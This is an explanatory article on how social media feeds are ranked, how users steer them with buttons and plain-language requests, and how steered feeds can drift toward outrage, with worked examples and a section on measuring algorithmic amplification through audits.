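# Outrage in user-steered social media feeds and the limits that users cannot switch off

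## How feeds are ranked and what users can steer

A social media feed is the ordered list of posts or videos that a platform chooses for one user. Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, X and YouTube all build feeds by algorithm. For years users influenced their feeds mostly indirectly, through whom they followed, what they clicked and how long they watched. Between 2022 and late 2026, several platforms added ways to adjust the feed directly, first with buttons and sliders and then with requests in ordinary language. A steering request is any explicit instruction a user gives in one of these ways.

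A steering request changes only part of how a feed is produced. The platform still gathers the posts, predicts how the user will respond to them and earns money from the user's attention. This underlying system determines how much a request can change and how a feed might grow angrier when nobody asked for anger.

### Collecting, scoring and assembling

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, compared the feeds of five platforms and found the same three stages in all of them.

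In the first stage, the platform collects anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, some appear because a friend commented on them, and the rest have no link to the user. Many safety complaints about feeds concern this last group, since the user never signalled any wish to see those posts. Facebook runs two separate systems. One, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, handles posts from friends, groups and pages the user has chosen, and uses a lightweight model to cut the pool to about 500 posts before the main scoring starts. The other, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, handles suggestions from strangers.

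The second stage gives each candidate a score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, write the usual formula as

score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(u, i)

Here u is the user and i is the item (one post or video). Each fₖ(u, i) is a signal about that pair, most often the predicted probability that the user will take action k on the item, such as liking, replying to or sharing it. The weight wₖ sets how much action k counts. The platform multiplies each signal by its weight and adds up the results, as Σₖ indicates. A few signals don't depend on the user, such as the estimated chance that a post breaks the platform's content rules.

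Changing the weights can reorder a feed even when the user and the posts stay the same, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report to the moderators −50. A photograph of a lake has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.02% chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.19. A post sneering at a rival party has a 4% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a report, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24. It ranks above the photograph, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and ten times as likely to report it. If the weight on replies is halved, the photograph scores 0.14 and ranks above the sneering post, which scores 0.09.

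X offers the most detailed public example. It released the code of its main feed, For You, on January 20, 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, after its owner Elon Musk had promised a new release every four weeks. In the description accompanying the May version, X (2026) lists fifteen actions that its model predicts for each post. Eleven suggest interest, including likes, replies, reposts, clicks, time spent on the post ("dwell") and following the author. The other four suggest annoyance: marking a post "not interested", muting its author, blocking its author and reporting the post. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. The description shows which weights are positive or negative but not their sizes, which, as the example above suggests, affect the ranking a good deal. An older version of the formula included numerical weights, and the Knight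 First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* reports that predicted negative feedback had a high weight in that version. Such figures soon go out of date because platforms often adjust their weights. Platforms usually choose them through A/B tests, giving random groups of users different weights and comparing what the groups do.

The predictions are based on the user's past behaviour. X's model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, and its main input is the user's record of likes, replies and shares. X says it has removed every hand-built feature and most rules of thumb. Facebook predicts a wider range of behaviour, including whether the user will take a screenshot of a post, send it privately through another app, scroll straight past it or join a group.

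In the third stage, the platform turns the scores into a feed. It mostly sorts posts from highest to lowest score, then makes adjustments. Facebook avoids showing several videos in a row. X lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, then picks the top posts and filters out deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. Platforms add advertisements around this point and sometimes insert posts for reasons of their own. Leaked TikTok documents quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's comparison describe "heating", in which staff push chosen videos into feeds until they reach a target number of views.

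### Behaviour as a stand-in for wishes

Engagement means anything users do with a post that a platform can count, such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. Engagement-based ranking orders posts mainly by how likely the user is to do these things. All the systems above also use other signals, but most of the terms in X's published sum and in Meta's published lists are predictions of engagement.

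Platforms rank posts by engagement partly because they sell attention to advertisers, and engagement measures attention. There is also a practical reason. A company might want to show people posts they find interesting, but it cannot observe interest, and asking users after every post would tire them. The Knight First Amendment Institute knew of no platform that does so, though some run occasional surveys. YouTube combines predicted watch time with an estimate of how much the user will value watching. Most companies use a proxy, something they can count and believe goes along with enjoyment.

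In economics, a revealed preference is what a user's behaviour suggests they want, and a stated preference is what they say they want when asked. The two often agree, but they differ when, for example, someone means to watch long history documentaries and keeps tapping on arguments. Neither is necessarily the more accurate guide. People misjudge their own tastes, and some of their requests are aspirations they will never act on. But people also do things they regret, and a count of replies doesn't show whether they were written in delight or anger.

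Steering requests add stated preferences to a system that otherwise relies on revealed preferences. In the simplest design, which Carroll and colleagues propose, the request is added to the sum as one more weighted term. They also note that a request that acts only in the second stage can reorder the candidates but cannot add to them, whatever its weight. If the first stage collected no calm political posts, asking for calm politics will do little.

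### Anger, hostility and broken rules

Outrage content consists of posts that express or provoke moral anger, especially at another group. Moral anger is anger at someone for doing wrong, such as a commuter's anger on learning that the rail company faked its safety inspections, as opposed to ordinary anger about a late train.

Hostility to a group is different from anger. The post about the faked inspections may be very angry without showing ill will toward any group of citizens. A deadpan joke that one party's voters are too stupid to read expresses contempt without anger, and software that looks for angry language could easily miss it. Posts that express anger at people on the other side combine the two and are the central case of outrage content. Studies differ in which of these they measure. One may measure whether readers think a post expresses anger, and another whether they think it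 attacks an opposing group, so a finding from the first may not hold for the second.

A post can be angry and hostile without breaking a platform's rules. Large platforms forbid threats, for instance, but generally allow a user to call a minister a disgrace. Some angry posts are also valuable, because people who expose corruption usually want their readers to be angry. A limit on outrage content therefore raises harder questions than a limit on threats, and a classifier that finds rule-breaking posts cannot replace one that finds outrage.

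Such posts may increase affective polarization among their readers, which is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Surveys often ask people to rate their feelings toward each side from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50. If the second rating falls to 25, the gap widens to 55, even if the person's opinions on tax or immigration have not changed.

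Drift is a rise over time in the share of outrage content in a feed, beyond what the user asked for or would endorse on reflection. If a user asks for more election news and the outrage share then goes from 5% of the feed to 15%, some of that increase may come from the subject, because campaign coverage is often heated. If the user knew this and still wanted the coverage, that part of the increase is not drift, but the rest is. This definition is hard to apply because the share a user would endorse on reflection, unlike the share of outrage in the feed, cannot be observed directly. Researchers can ask users or offer them alternatives, but they cannot infer the answer from clicks, because whether clicks reflect what users would endorse is itself in dispute.

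### From see-less buttons to plain language

The oldest common way for users to steer a feed is a button on a single post. Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in October 2022 and later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested", according to an update to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Pressing one temporarily raises or lowers the ranking score of that post and others like it. Meta has added many other controls, listed in its *User Control*, including hidden words, a 30-day pause on suggested posts, and settings for how much sensitive or political content the system may recommend.

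A button leaves the platform to guess whether the user objected to the topic, the author or the tone. Sliders and topic lists remove part of the guesswork. TikTok's Manage Topics has a slider for each of several broad subjects, such as sports, humour and current affairs, according to Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch survey. The same article says TikTok later added keyword filters that also catch synonyms, so a user who blocks "remodeling" also blocks "renovation". Instagram's Your Algorithm displays the topics that Instagram has inferred from the user's viewing, as AFP's *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025) explained at the launch, and lets the user correct the list. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* pointed out that nobody can use it to ask for fewer ads.

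X's Custom Timelines let a user pin a feed about one of more than 75 topics in a separate tab beside the general feed. MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* notes that a tool for snoozing topics in the general feed came out on the same day. X uses Grok, its in-house language model, to sort posts into topics. In his post announcing the feature, which IBTimes UK's *X 'Custom Timelines' Explained* reproduces, Nikita Bier credited "Grok's understanding of every post".

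Topic settings give users little control over outrage. Calm and furious posts about immigration fall under the same topic, so a user who turns "current affairs" down sees less of both, and turning it up doesn't let them choose which kind they get. Users can make that distinction with plain-language requests. The sample requests in *CTRL-Rec* include "funny and witty but not mean" and "never show me angry content about U.S. politics", neither of which a topic list could express.

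Threads, Meta's text-based network, adopted this form early. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of, and the feed adjusts for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds, so one person's preferences can spread. The later Your Algo keeps requests private and lets users choose a duration of one, three or seven days, according to Meta's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads*. Both features present requests as a way to choose topics and let them expire, but Meta offers no such expiry date for the user's record of past engagement.

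Facebook's version is the most conversational. After a user presses "Interested" or "Not interested", the app may ask what they liked or disliked, and they can answer in their own words. Sunil (2026), in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, quotes Meta's promise that recommendations will adapt "within the same session". Sunil describes the October release as the feature's launch on Facebook, while Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, treats it as an extension of an existing Facebook topic control. Either way, Facebook began taking requests through a chatbot prompt in October.

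On Bluesky, outside developers can write the ranking rule for a feed and any user can subscribe to it, so users steer by choosing whose feed to read. Threads also has custom feeds, which users build from topics and people they choose. Bluesky introduced custom feeds in 2023 and Threads in 2024, according to the news report *X finally adds custom timelines*.

| Product | First offered | Where, or to whom | Source |
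|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: Show more / Show less | October 2022 | Posts in the main feed | Meta |
| Bluesky: custom feeds | 2023 | Feeds that users pin to the home screen | *X finally adds custom timelines* |
| TikTok: Manage Topics | 2024 | The For You feed | Ammon News |
| Instagram: Your Algorithm | December 2025 | Reels at first; Feed and Explore from June 2026 | Sunil |
| Threads: Dear Algo | February 2026 | US, UK, Australia, New Zealand | Meta |
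| X: Custom Timelines | April 21, 2026 | Paying subscribers on iOS | IBTimes UK, MacRumors |
| Threads: Your Algo | June 2026 | The Dear Algo countries and Canada | Meta |
| Facebook: plain-language requests | October 2026 | Feed and Reels | Hutchinson |

### The integrity floor

An integrity floor is a minimum standard for what a feed may show or promote that no user setting can lower. The term is not standard. "Integrity" is the industry's word for work against abuse and harmful content, and "floor" conveys that users may ask for more protection than the minimum but not less. Companies use other names for it, including recommendation guidelines, eligibility rules (which determine whether a post can be considered for the feed at all), and, more loosely, guardrails. Engineers also use "guardrails" for measurements that a new version of a product must not worsen.

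Facebook applies two sets of rules to the posts it considers for a feed. Its Community Standards cover the whole site, and posts that break them may not be included, whether they come from accounts the user follows or from strangers. Suggested posts from strangers must also meet Meta's Recommendation Guidelines. A post that fails them never becomes a candidate, and users cannot bring it back by asking for it, because their requests only promote posts that are already candidates. The reasoning is that a platform is more responsible for what it suggests than for what users seek out.

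Users can change some safety settings, so these settings are not among the limits that users cannot switch off. Users can mute words and block accounts, and later undo either choice. Meta's sensitive-content control is a default because users can adjust it.

Demotion is a milder measure than exclusion because it ranks a post lower without removing it. Meta refers to "integrity processes" that reduce the spread of problematic content from accounts a user follows. Demotion typically relies on a harm score, a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a post is to belong to a category the floor covers. A platform can include that score in the ranking sum with a negative weight, but this penalty alone is not a floor, because high enough predicted engagement or a strong enough user request can outweigh it.

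## Finding the routes by which a steered feed drifts toward outrage

A steered feed can grow angrier in five ways. The user may ask for outrage. The user may ask for something harmless, but the feed then ranks the matching posts by predicted engagement and selects the angriest. The topic may consist largely of hostile posts. The request may expire or lose influence while the user's reactions to the posts it brought up keep shaping the feed. Or the user may adopt a request that someone else wrote.

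Anyone repairing a feed needs to know which of these routes is causing the drift, because a change that blocks one can leave another untouched or make it worse. For example, giving users' requests more weight reduces the influence of engagement but also makes a request for outrage more effective.

### When the user asks for outrage

A user can type "show me the other party making fools of themselves", and a capable system will comply. On Bluesky, SkyFeed and Graze also let people build feeds from topics, keywords, authors and emotional signals, according to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026). In principle, someone could use these tools to build a feed that selects for anger and then share it.

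Extra outrage is drift if the system goes beyond what the user asked for, as when a football fan asks for heated arguments about a transfer and also gets posts expressing contempt for the rival club's supporters. It can also be drift if the request came from a passing mood. Someone who writes a request minutes after a televised debate may not stand by it a day later, when it is still active. Typed requests can be impulsive, even though they look more considered than clicks. If the user gets what they asked for and would still want it the next morning, the extra outrage is not drift.

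Other requests don't name an emotion and are ambiguous. "Politicians being held to account" could mean court reports or insults, and a language model used to select matching posts might well include both.

### How a plain-language request enters the score

The *CTRL-Rec* paper gives the clearest public account of how a request can work inside an ordinary ranking system. Carroll and colleagues keep the usual weighted sum as a base score and add one term:

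score(u, i, r) = score_base(u, i) + w_control × v(u, i, r)

Here r is the user's request, and v(u, i, r) estimates how satisfied user u would be with item i given that request. The weight w_control sets how much this estimate counts relative to the base score. The request changes only v, so no request can remove the predicted clicks, replies and shares from the base score.

To compute v exactly, a platform would have to ask a language model about every item each time a user made a request, which is impractical with millions or billions of items. Carroll and colleagues trained a substitute on films that needs less computation. They had one language model write requests that users in the MovieLens database of film ratings might make, in ten categories ranging from passing moods ("need something short") to strict filters ("Horror from 1990s BUT NOT zombies"). A second language model then scored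 how well randomly chosen films matched each request. This produced 220,000 simulated judgments without any human judges.

From these judgments they trained two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. One list represents the user and the request, and the other represents the film. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products approximates v. The platform can prepare the lists for all its items in advance, so it only has to compute one new list for each request. This takes little enough computation that the platform can use the approximation to choose which candidates to collect, as well as to order them.

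Besides a simulation of how far requests can move a set of recommendations, the main test was a study of 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each participant spent eight minutes looking for films with only genre and decade filters, and eight minutes with the same filters plus plain-language requests. On a seven-point scale, requests raised the average rating for control from 4.4 to 5.4, for ease of expressing preferences from 3.2 to 6.2, and for satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7. Participants marked 16% of the recommended films "Interested" when they could make requests and 14% when they could not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

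Carroll and colleagues tested their method on films rather than social media posts. Films don't draw viewers into arguments or insult their neighbours, and pressing "Interested" is closer to stating a preference than an angry reply to a stranger is. Blending the raw scores for engagement and fit with the request had worked poorly, so Carroll and colleagues ranked all the films on each score and blended the ranks. They set w_control to 0.995, which leaves engagement a weight of 0.005 if the two weights add up to 1. The study therefore shows that people like being able to make requests, but it provides little evidence about what happens when engagement keeps a substantial share of the score.

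### A harmless request that brings up angry posts

A simplified version of the rule shows what can happen then. Let E be a post's predicted engagement and V its fit with the request, both from 0 to 1, and let the two weights add up to 1:

score = (1 − w)E + wV

Suppose a user asks for "more local politics". The numbers here are invented. A calm post explaining the council's budget has E = 0.30 and V = 0.80. A hostile post calling the councillors' supporters parasites has E = 0.90 and V = 0.70. The hostile post fits the request slightly less well, but it is still about local politics.

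| Weight on the request (w) | Calm post | Hostile post | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.80 | Hostile |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.74 | Hostile |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.72 | Calm |

At w = 0.8 the request counts four times as much as engagement, but the hostile post still ranks first, and it stays there until w passes about 0.857. The hostile post is ahead by 0.60 on engagement and behind by 0.10 on fit, so the two posts' scores are equal when (1 − w) × 0.60 = w × 0.10, which gives w = 0.60/0.70.

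The closer two posts are in fit, the higher w has to be for fit to outweigh engagement. If they fit the request equally well, V cancels out and engagement alone decides their order at any w below 1. A broad request such as "more local politics" produces many near-ties because hundreds of posts are plainly about local politics, so the system fills the top of the feed with the ones people are most likely to react to.

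Users can widen the gap in fit between the calm post and the hostile one by mentioning tone. If they ask for "calm local politics" and the hostile post's fit drops to 0.20, the calm post ranks higher at any weight above 0.5. But this protects only users who think of tone in advance and whose system can recognise it.

The weight also means different things in different systems. Suppose a system blends each post's ranks for fit and engagement, with weight w on fit, and the lowest blended rank wins. A calm post ranks 40th of 1,000 for fit and 700th for engagement, while a hostile post ranks 90th for fit and 5th for engagement. At w = 0.8, the hostile post wins, with 73 against 172. At the Letterboxd study's 0.995, the calm post wins, with about 43 against 90. If a platform sets this weight by A/B tests judged on engagement, and angry posts hold attention better than the posts users request,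 the tests will push the platform towards a lower weight on requests.

The invented example assumes that people engage more with hostile posts than with calm ones, and that they do so without wanting more hostility. If the second assumption were false, high engagement would be a fair reason to rank the hostile post first.

### Engaging without endorsing

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, the same inference would probably have been right.

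The model divides the user into two decision-makers: an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2, whose preferences count as the user's actual ones. The user sees posts one at a time. If a post appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next without considering whether to stop; otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.

Four quantities determine what happens. While system 2 is still interested, a post is worth v̄ to it on average. Whatever else the user could be doing is worth W per post. After each post, system 2 wants to continue with probability q. A post appeals to system 1 with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

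A session then has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough, on average 1/(1 − q) posts, each with a net benefit of v̄ − W. In the second, system 1 keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases together gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

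If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all.

A platform cannot tell from session length alone whether a change to the feed has helped users. As an invented example, let v̄ = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9. With no moreishness (p = 0), the user reads 10 posts on average and gains 5. The platform then changes the mix of posts, and the average session lengthens to 14 posts. If this is because the new posts are moreish (p = 0.8), the user's gain falls to 1. If it is because they hold system 2's interest for longer, with p still 0, the gain rises to 7.

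If the platform keeps adding moreish posts, sessions peak at 15 posts, when p is about 0.83 and the user gains nothing. Beyond that point the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this explains why some people spend hours on a platform and then suddenly delete their accounts. The platform in their model is meant only to make its users happy, so the mistake doesn't require greed, though advertising revenue may give a real company less reason to look for the mistake.

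The model doesn't address anger, so applying it to outrage content requires assuming that hostile posts are unusually moreish. That is plausible, but the model doesn't establish it. The model also allows for angry posts that people value. In one of the paper's examples, moreishness and value rise together, and the user is better off with more of both up to a point and worse off beyond it. An angry exposé of faked safety inspections could fall within the range where the user is better off. A user who enjoys arguing might also dispute that the part of them that wants to stop is the real one.

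People also share posts for reasons that have little to do with what they want to read. *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) found that when partisans share messages in moral-emotional language, others see them as more strongly attached to their own side, but also as less open-minded and less worthwhile for people on the other side to talk to. Sharing can therefore be a way to show loyalty. However, the study found only mixed evidence that briefly making people's political identity more salient increased this sharing.

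Wide sharing also doesn't always bring more demanding kinds of support. A study used a classifier trained to detect moral outrage on more than 1.2 million X posts linking to 24,785 Change.org petitions. Posts expressing outrage spread further but did not reliably bring signatures, according to the headline of PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online but doesn't always inspire people to sign*.

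A steering request does not automatically fill this gap. E estimates what the user will do, and V estimates how well a post matches the user's words. Neither measures whether the user would be glad to have seen the post. In the local-politics example, the hostile post's V of 0.70 means only that it is mostly on topic.

### Which language attracts engagement

Studies of whether hostile posts attract more engagement have mostly counted words in public posts and checked which were shared more. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, studied moral-emotional words, which combine a moral judgment with a feeling. In their Twitter data on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, each such word was associated with about 20% more retweets, an effect they called moral contagion.

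Burton, Cruz and Hahn, in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, doubted that correlations in such large and noisy data could support the claim. They illustrated the problem with "XYZ contagion", an invented measure that counts the letters X, Y and Z in each message. In a passage that Bownds (2022) reproduces, they report that a higher count predicted more sharing in four of their six collections of tweets. People don't share tweets because of these letters, so a positive correlation in a few datasets is weak evidence for any particular cause.

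Later work answers part of this criticism. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the original analysis on 849,266 new messages, following a preregistered plan, and found about 15% more sharing per moral-emotional word. The messages concerned American disputes, including the Kavanaugh hearings, the death of George Floyd and pandemic masks (Tech Policy Press, *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook, Twitter*). They then pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering about 4.8 million observations, and estimated a 12% increase per word. The 95% confidence interval ran from 6% to 19%, so the effect is real on average but smaller than the first study suggested.

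The measured effect of moral language on retweets depends heavily on how researchers identify that language. Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, re-analysed nine Twitter datasets, three from the 2017 study and six from its critics, and compared a word list with labels from a small language model. With the model's labels, posts with moral content got significantly more retweets in seven of the nine datasets. In the #MeToo data, moral language was associated with 9% fewer retweets when identified by the word list and 92% more when identified by the model. Neither method found a significant effect in the same-sex marriage data. The model agreed with human labels only slightly more often than the word lists did (72% of the time against 68% to 70%), so its larger estimates also need some caution.

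Words about political opponents are more strongly associated with sharing. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted words referring to the poster's own political side and to the other side, including politicians' names and labels such as "leftist" or "conservative".

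| Each additional word of this kind | Associated change in sharing |
|---|---|
| About the other political side | +67% |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| About the poster's own side | No significant change |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

On Facebook, each additional word about the other side was also associated with about 2.2 times as many "angry" reactions. "Haha" reactions rose steeply too, which suggests that readers were sometimes mocking their opponents rather than raging at them. Rathje and colleagues contrast this with surveys in which people say they do not want political leaders to express partisan animosity.

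The word count measures how often posts mention opponents, not how hostile they are toward them. One of the most shared posts from liberal outlets simply announced that President Trump had been impeached, and it counted as out-group language because it named him. The data come mostly from the years before the 2020 election. A later study of events in 2024, *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, found that out-group hostility was still ordinarily the strongest predictor of engagement for both parties. But immediately after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and after Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, solidarity with one's own side became significantly more predictive.

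These studies make it likely that a ranking system trained on engagement will often give hostile political posts a higher E than calm ones. The studies average over everyone who saw a post, so they do not show how large the difference is for any one user. They also do not separate people's tastes from the platform's influence, because a post that the algorithm showed to more people had more chances to be shared. Audits that compare differently ranked feeds are needed to separate the two.

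### When most posts on a topic are hostile

If most of the candidate posts are hostile, the feed will probably be hostile even with engagement removed from the score. Suppose 60 of the 100 recent posts about a disputed housing plan attack one group or another. A user who asks for news of the plan and gets a random selection of those posts will find about 60% of them hostile, even if only 5% of the rest of their feed is. The result is the same at w = 1 if the hostile posts fit the request as well as the others do. If they fit it better, perhaps because they name the plan in every line, putting more weight on the request increases the hostile share.

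Part of this comes from the subject itself and, as with election coverage, isn't necessarily drift. But engagement-based ranking can also shape what people post. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes creators as part of the feedback loop, since they move toward formats and topics known to attract engagement, such as emotionally charged ones. In the data from Rathje and colleagues, words about the other side were associated with 99% more sharing for members of Congress and 41% more for news outlets. If politicians respond to that reward, a feed that is asked for politics will draw on posts that earlier rankings have made more hostile.

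Some evidence suggests that emotional tone differs between topic feeds. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (2026) estimated how using particular Bluesky feeds changed the language of users' posts. Anger words rose by about 36% both among users of the News feed and among users of Blacksky, a community feed. Among users of the Science feed, the estimated rise was 8%, too small to distinguish from zero. Even the larger increases were modest compared with the ordinary variation between users, at about 0.14 standard deviations. News and Blacksky users also used words of debate and contestation, such as "unfair" and "hater", less often. The study did not measure what the feeds showed users, and it counted anger of every kind, including anger at injustice.

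A request applied at the collecting stage, as in CTRL-Rec, can bring in calmer posts from a wider pool, but only if someone has written them. If a local dispute has produced three careful posts and two hundred furious ones, the system can show the three, but after that it has to repeat them, change the subject or show the furious ones.

### What remains when the request ends

On Meta's Threads, a user's request to change their feed expires within days. Their reactions to the posts it brings up can affect the feed for longer, because the system adds those reactions to the record it uses to predict the user's behaviour.

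A hypothetical user has a feed that is mostly about gardening. The system predicts an engagement of 0.40 for a typical gardening post and 0.30 for a hostile post about the council (the numbers are again invented). The user asks to see more about the local election for the next three days. Many of the election posts are hostile, and the user replies to several, mainly to correct them, so the system raises its prediction for such posts to 0.60. When the request ends, w falls to 0 and the feed goes back to ranking by engagement. The hostile posts now rank above the gardening posts, so the user keeps seeing them.

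De Pasquale and colleagues describe this kind of loop in general terms. The system decides what users see, and their reactions become new training data, so small distortions compound. Two of the biases they list are especially relevant here. Users can react only to posts they have been shown, so the system gets no data on how they would have received the calm posts it left out. Posts near the top also get more attention regardless of merit, which makes the system's first guess look better than it was. The users may change as well. For example, two weeks of political fights in a feed might make someone more willing to join the next one. In simplified notation, De Pasquale and colleagues model a user's next state as x(t+1) = f(x(t), y(t)), where x(t) is the user's present state and y(t) is what the system recommends.

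A request for calm can expire in the same way. While the user's request for "calm local politics" is active at w = 0.8, the hostile post scores 0.34 and the other post scores 0.70. When the request ends, their scores return to 0.90 and 0.30, and the hostile post ranks first again even though the user's wishes haven't changed.

A request can also lose influence while it is still active. The platform might lower w after an A/B test or split it among several simultaneous requests. The request's share of the score may also shrink as the system gathers more data on behaviour and predicts more confidently what will get a reply.

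The loop can also reduce outrage. If the user hides hostile posts or mutes their authors, and the system gives those actions enough negative weight, it will rank similar posts lower, and the feed may end up calmer than it was before the request.

### Copying someone else's request

Meta presents reposting a Dear Algo request as a way to try out someone else's preferences, and subscribing to a stranger's Bluesky feed works in much the same way. But a system like CTRL-Rec would combine a copied request with the new user's own engagement history, so the same words could produce a different feed.

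Suppose the person who wrote "more local politics" has never shown much interest in fights, so the hostile post from the earlier example has an E of only 0.20 for them. At w = 0.8, their feed puts the calm post first, by 0.70 to 0.60. They are pleased and recommend the request to a friend who often argues online. The request fails for the friend because the same hostile post has an E of 0.90 for them and ranks first, by 0.74 to 0.70.

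Public requests are also posts, and people may share them for the same reasons they share other posts. If moral-emotional wording and attacks on opponents attract shares, then "Dear Algo, show me everything these crooks are hiding" may be shared more than "Dear Algo, show me council minutes". Someone who reposts it to show which side they are on also changes their own feed for three days, perhaps without thinking much about that effect. Your Algo requests are private, so they cannot spread this way, but Meta introduced them alongside Dear Algo.

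Copying can also reduce outrage, because a carefully worded request for calm could help people who would not have thought of the wording. Nobody appears to have published figures on which kinds of request people copy.

### Which routes researchers have observed

No published study appears to have measured drift in a feed steered by plain-language requests. The nearest is *Bonsai* (2025), which had Bluesky users create feeds from written instructions and use them in daily life, between 8 and 264 times a week each. One participant asked the system to "avoid outrage-farming content, repetitive posts, and really political takes". Another wanted no news, no "quote-dunking" and nothing polarizing. These requests are evidence that some people use plain language to avoid outrage. The findings cover how participants expressed their intentions, adjusted their feeds and understood them, but not how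 the share of outrage in those feeds changed over time.

All five routes are therefore inferences when applied to plain-language steering, although direct evidence supports some of their parts. The comparisons in the table would help distinguish the routes in a real feed.

| Route | Comparison that would reveal it | What has direct evidence | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for outrage | The feed against what the user says about the request a day or a week later | Tools exist for building feeds by emotional signals | How often users ask, and how often they regret it |
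| Engagement picks the angriest posts that fit | The same candidates ranked with and without the engagement terms | Moral-emotional and out-group language goes with more sharing | That this outweighs a request at the weights platforms use |
| The topic's posts are mostly hostile | The outrage share of all candidates on the topic against that of the feed | Changes in users' anger words differ between topic feeds | That requests for such topics raise outrage beyond what users accept |
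| The request expires or loses influence | The feed before the request against the feed after it ends | Threads requests expire within days | That reactions during the request make the later feed angrier |
| The user copies a request | The author's feed against the copier's, under the same request | Threads lets users apply other people's requests | That copied requests produce more outrage than users expect |

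## Measuring how much outrage a ranking algorithm adds

Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under almost any ranking. To measure how much outrage the algorithm itself adds, researchers run audits that compare the posts it ranked for a user with the posts the same user would have seen under another rule. They collect both sets and label them before comparing. Some researchers build the feeds themselves and assign users to them at random.

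### Calculating amplification

Algorithmic amplification is the extra reach that a ranking system gives some kind of post relative to a baseline, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* defines it. For outrage content, it can be calculated from two shares:

amplification = (share in the ranked feed ÷ share in the baseline feed − 1) × 100%

In a made-up example, 12 of every 100 posts in a ranked feed are outrage content, compared with 8 of every 100 in the baseline, so amplification is 50%. A value of zero means the ranking doesn't change the share of outrage content, and a negative value means the ranked feed has less of it than the baseline.

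The amplification percentage can mislead without the two shares it compares. If outrage posts rise from 1% to 2% of a feed, the amplification is 100%, but someone who reads 50 posts a day sees only one extra outrage post every two days.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), an audit of X, averages within each account and then across accounts, so accounts that were active on more days don't count for more. Because its accounts browsed both the ranked and chronological feeds, activity in one feed may have changed the other. This would probably make the two feeds more alike and the measured amplification too small.

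### What each baseline can show

Every amplification figure depends on what the ranked feed is compared with. Tech Policy Press' *Making Amplification Measurable* lists chronological feeds, random selections and earlier versions of the same algorithm as possible baselines and argues that none of them is neutral.

Most audits use a chronological feed as the baseline, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Several platforms offer one, so people can choose it. It also holds the user's choice of accounts constant. Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court* notes that this baseline makes most sense on platforms such as Twitter, Instagram and TikTok, which have one central ranked feed and a clear set of followed accounts. It is harder to define on Facebook.

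Chronological feeds favour people who post often. In the model used by *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), an account's visibility in such a feed is strictly proportional to how much it posts. This can greatly change the result of an audit. Suppose a user follows 30 accounts that each post once a day and one account that posts 30 times a day. All of the busy account's posts are hostile, as are 5% of the others. About 53% of the chronological feed is then hostile, compared with only 8% of a feed that gives each account equal space. If the ranked feed is 20% hostile, the algorithm reduces hostility by 62% relative to the chronological feed but increases it by about 150% relative to the equal-space feed.

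The comparison also combines two effects of the algorithm, which reorders posts from followed accounts and adds posts from strangers. To isolate the reordering, a researcher can use the posts from followed accounts as a second baseline and check which ones the algorithm promotes, but this leaves out the strangers' posts.

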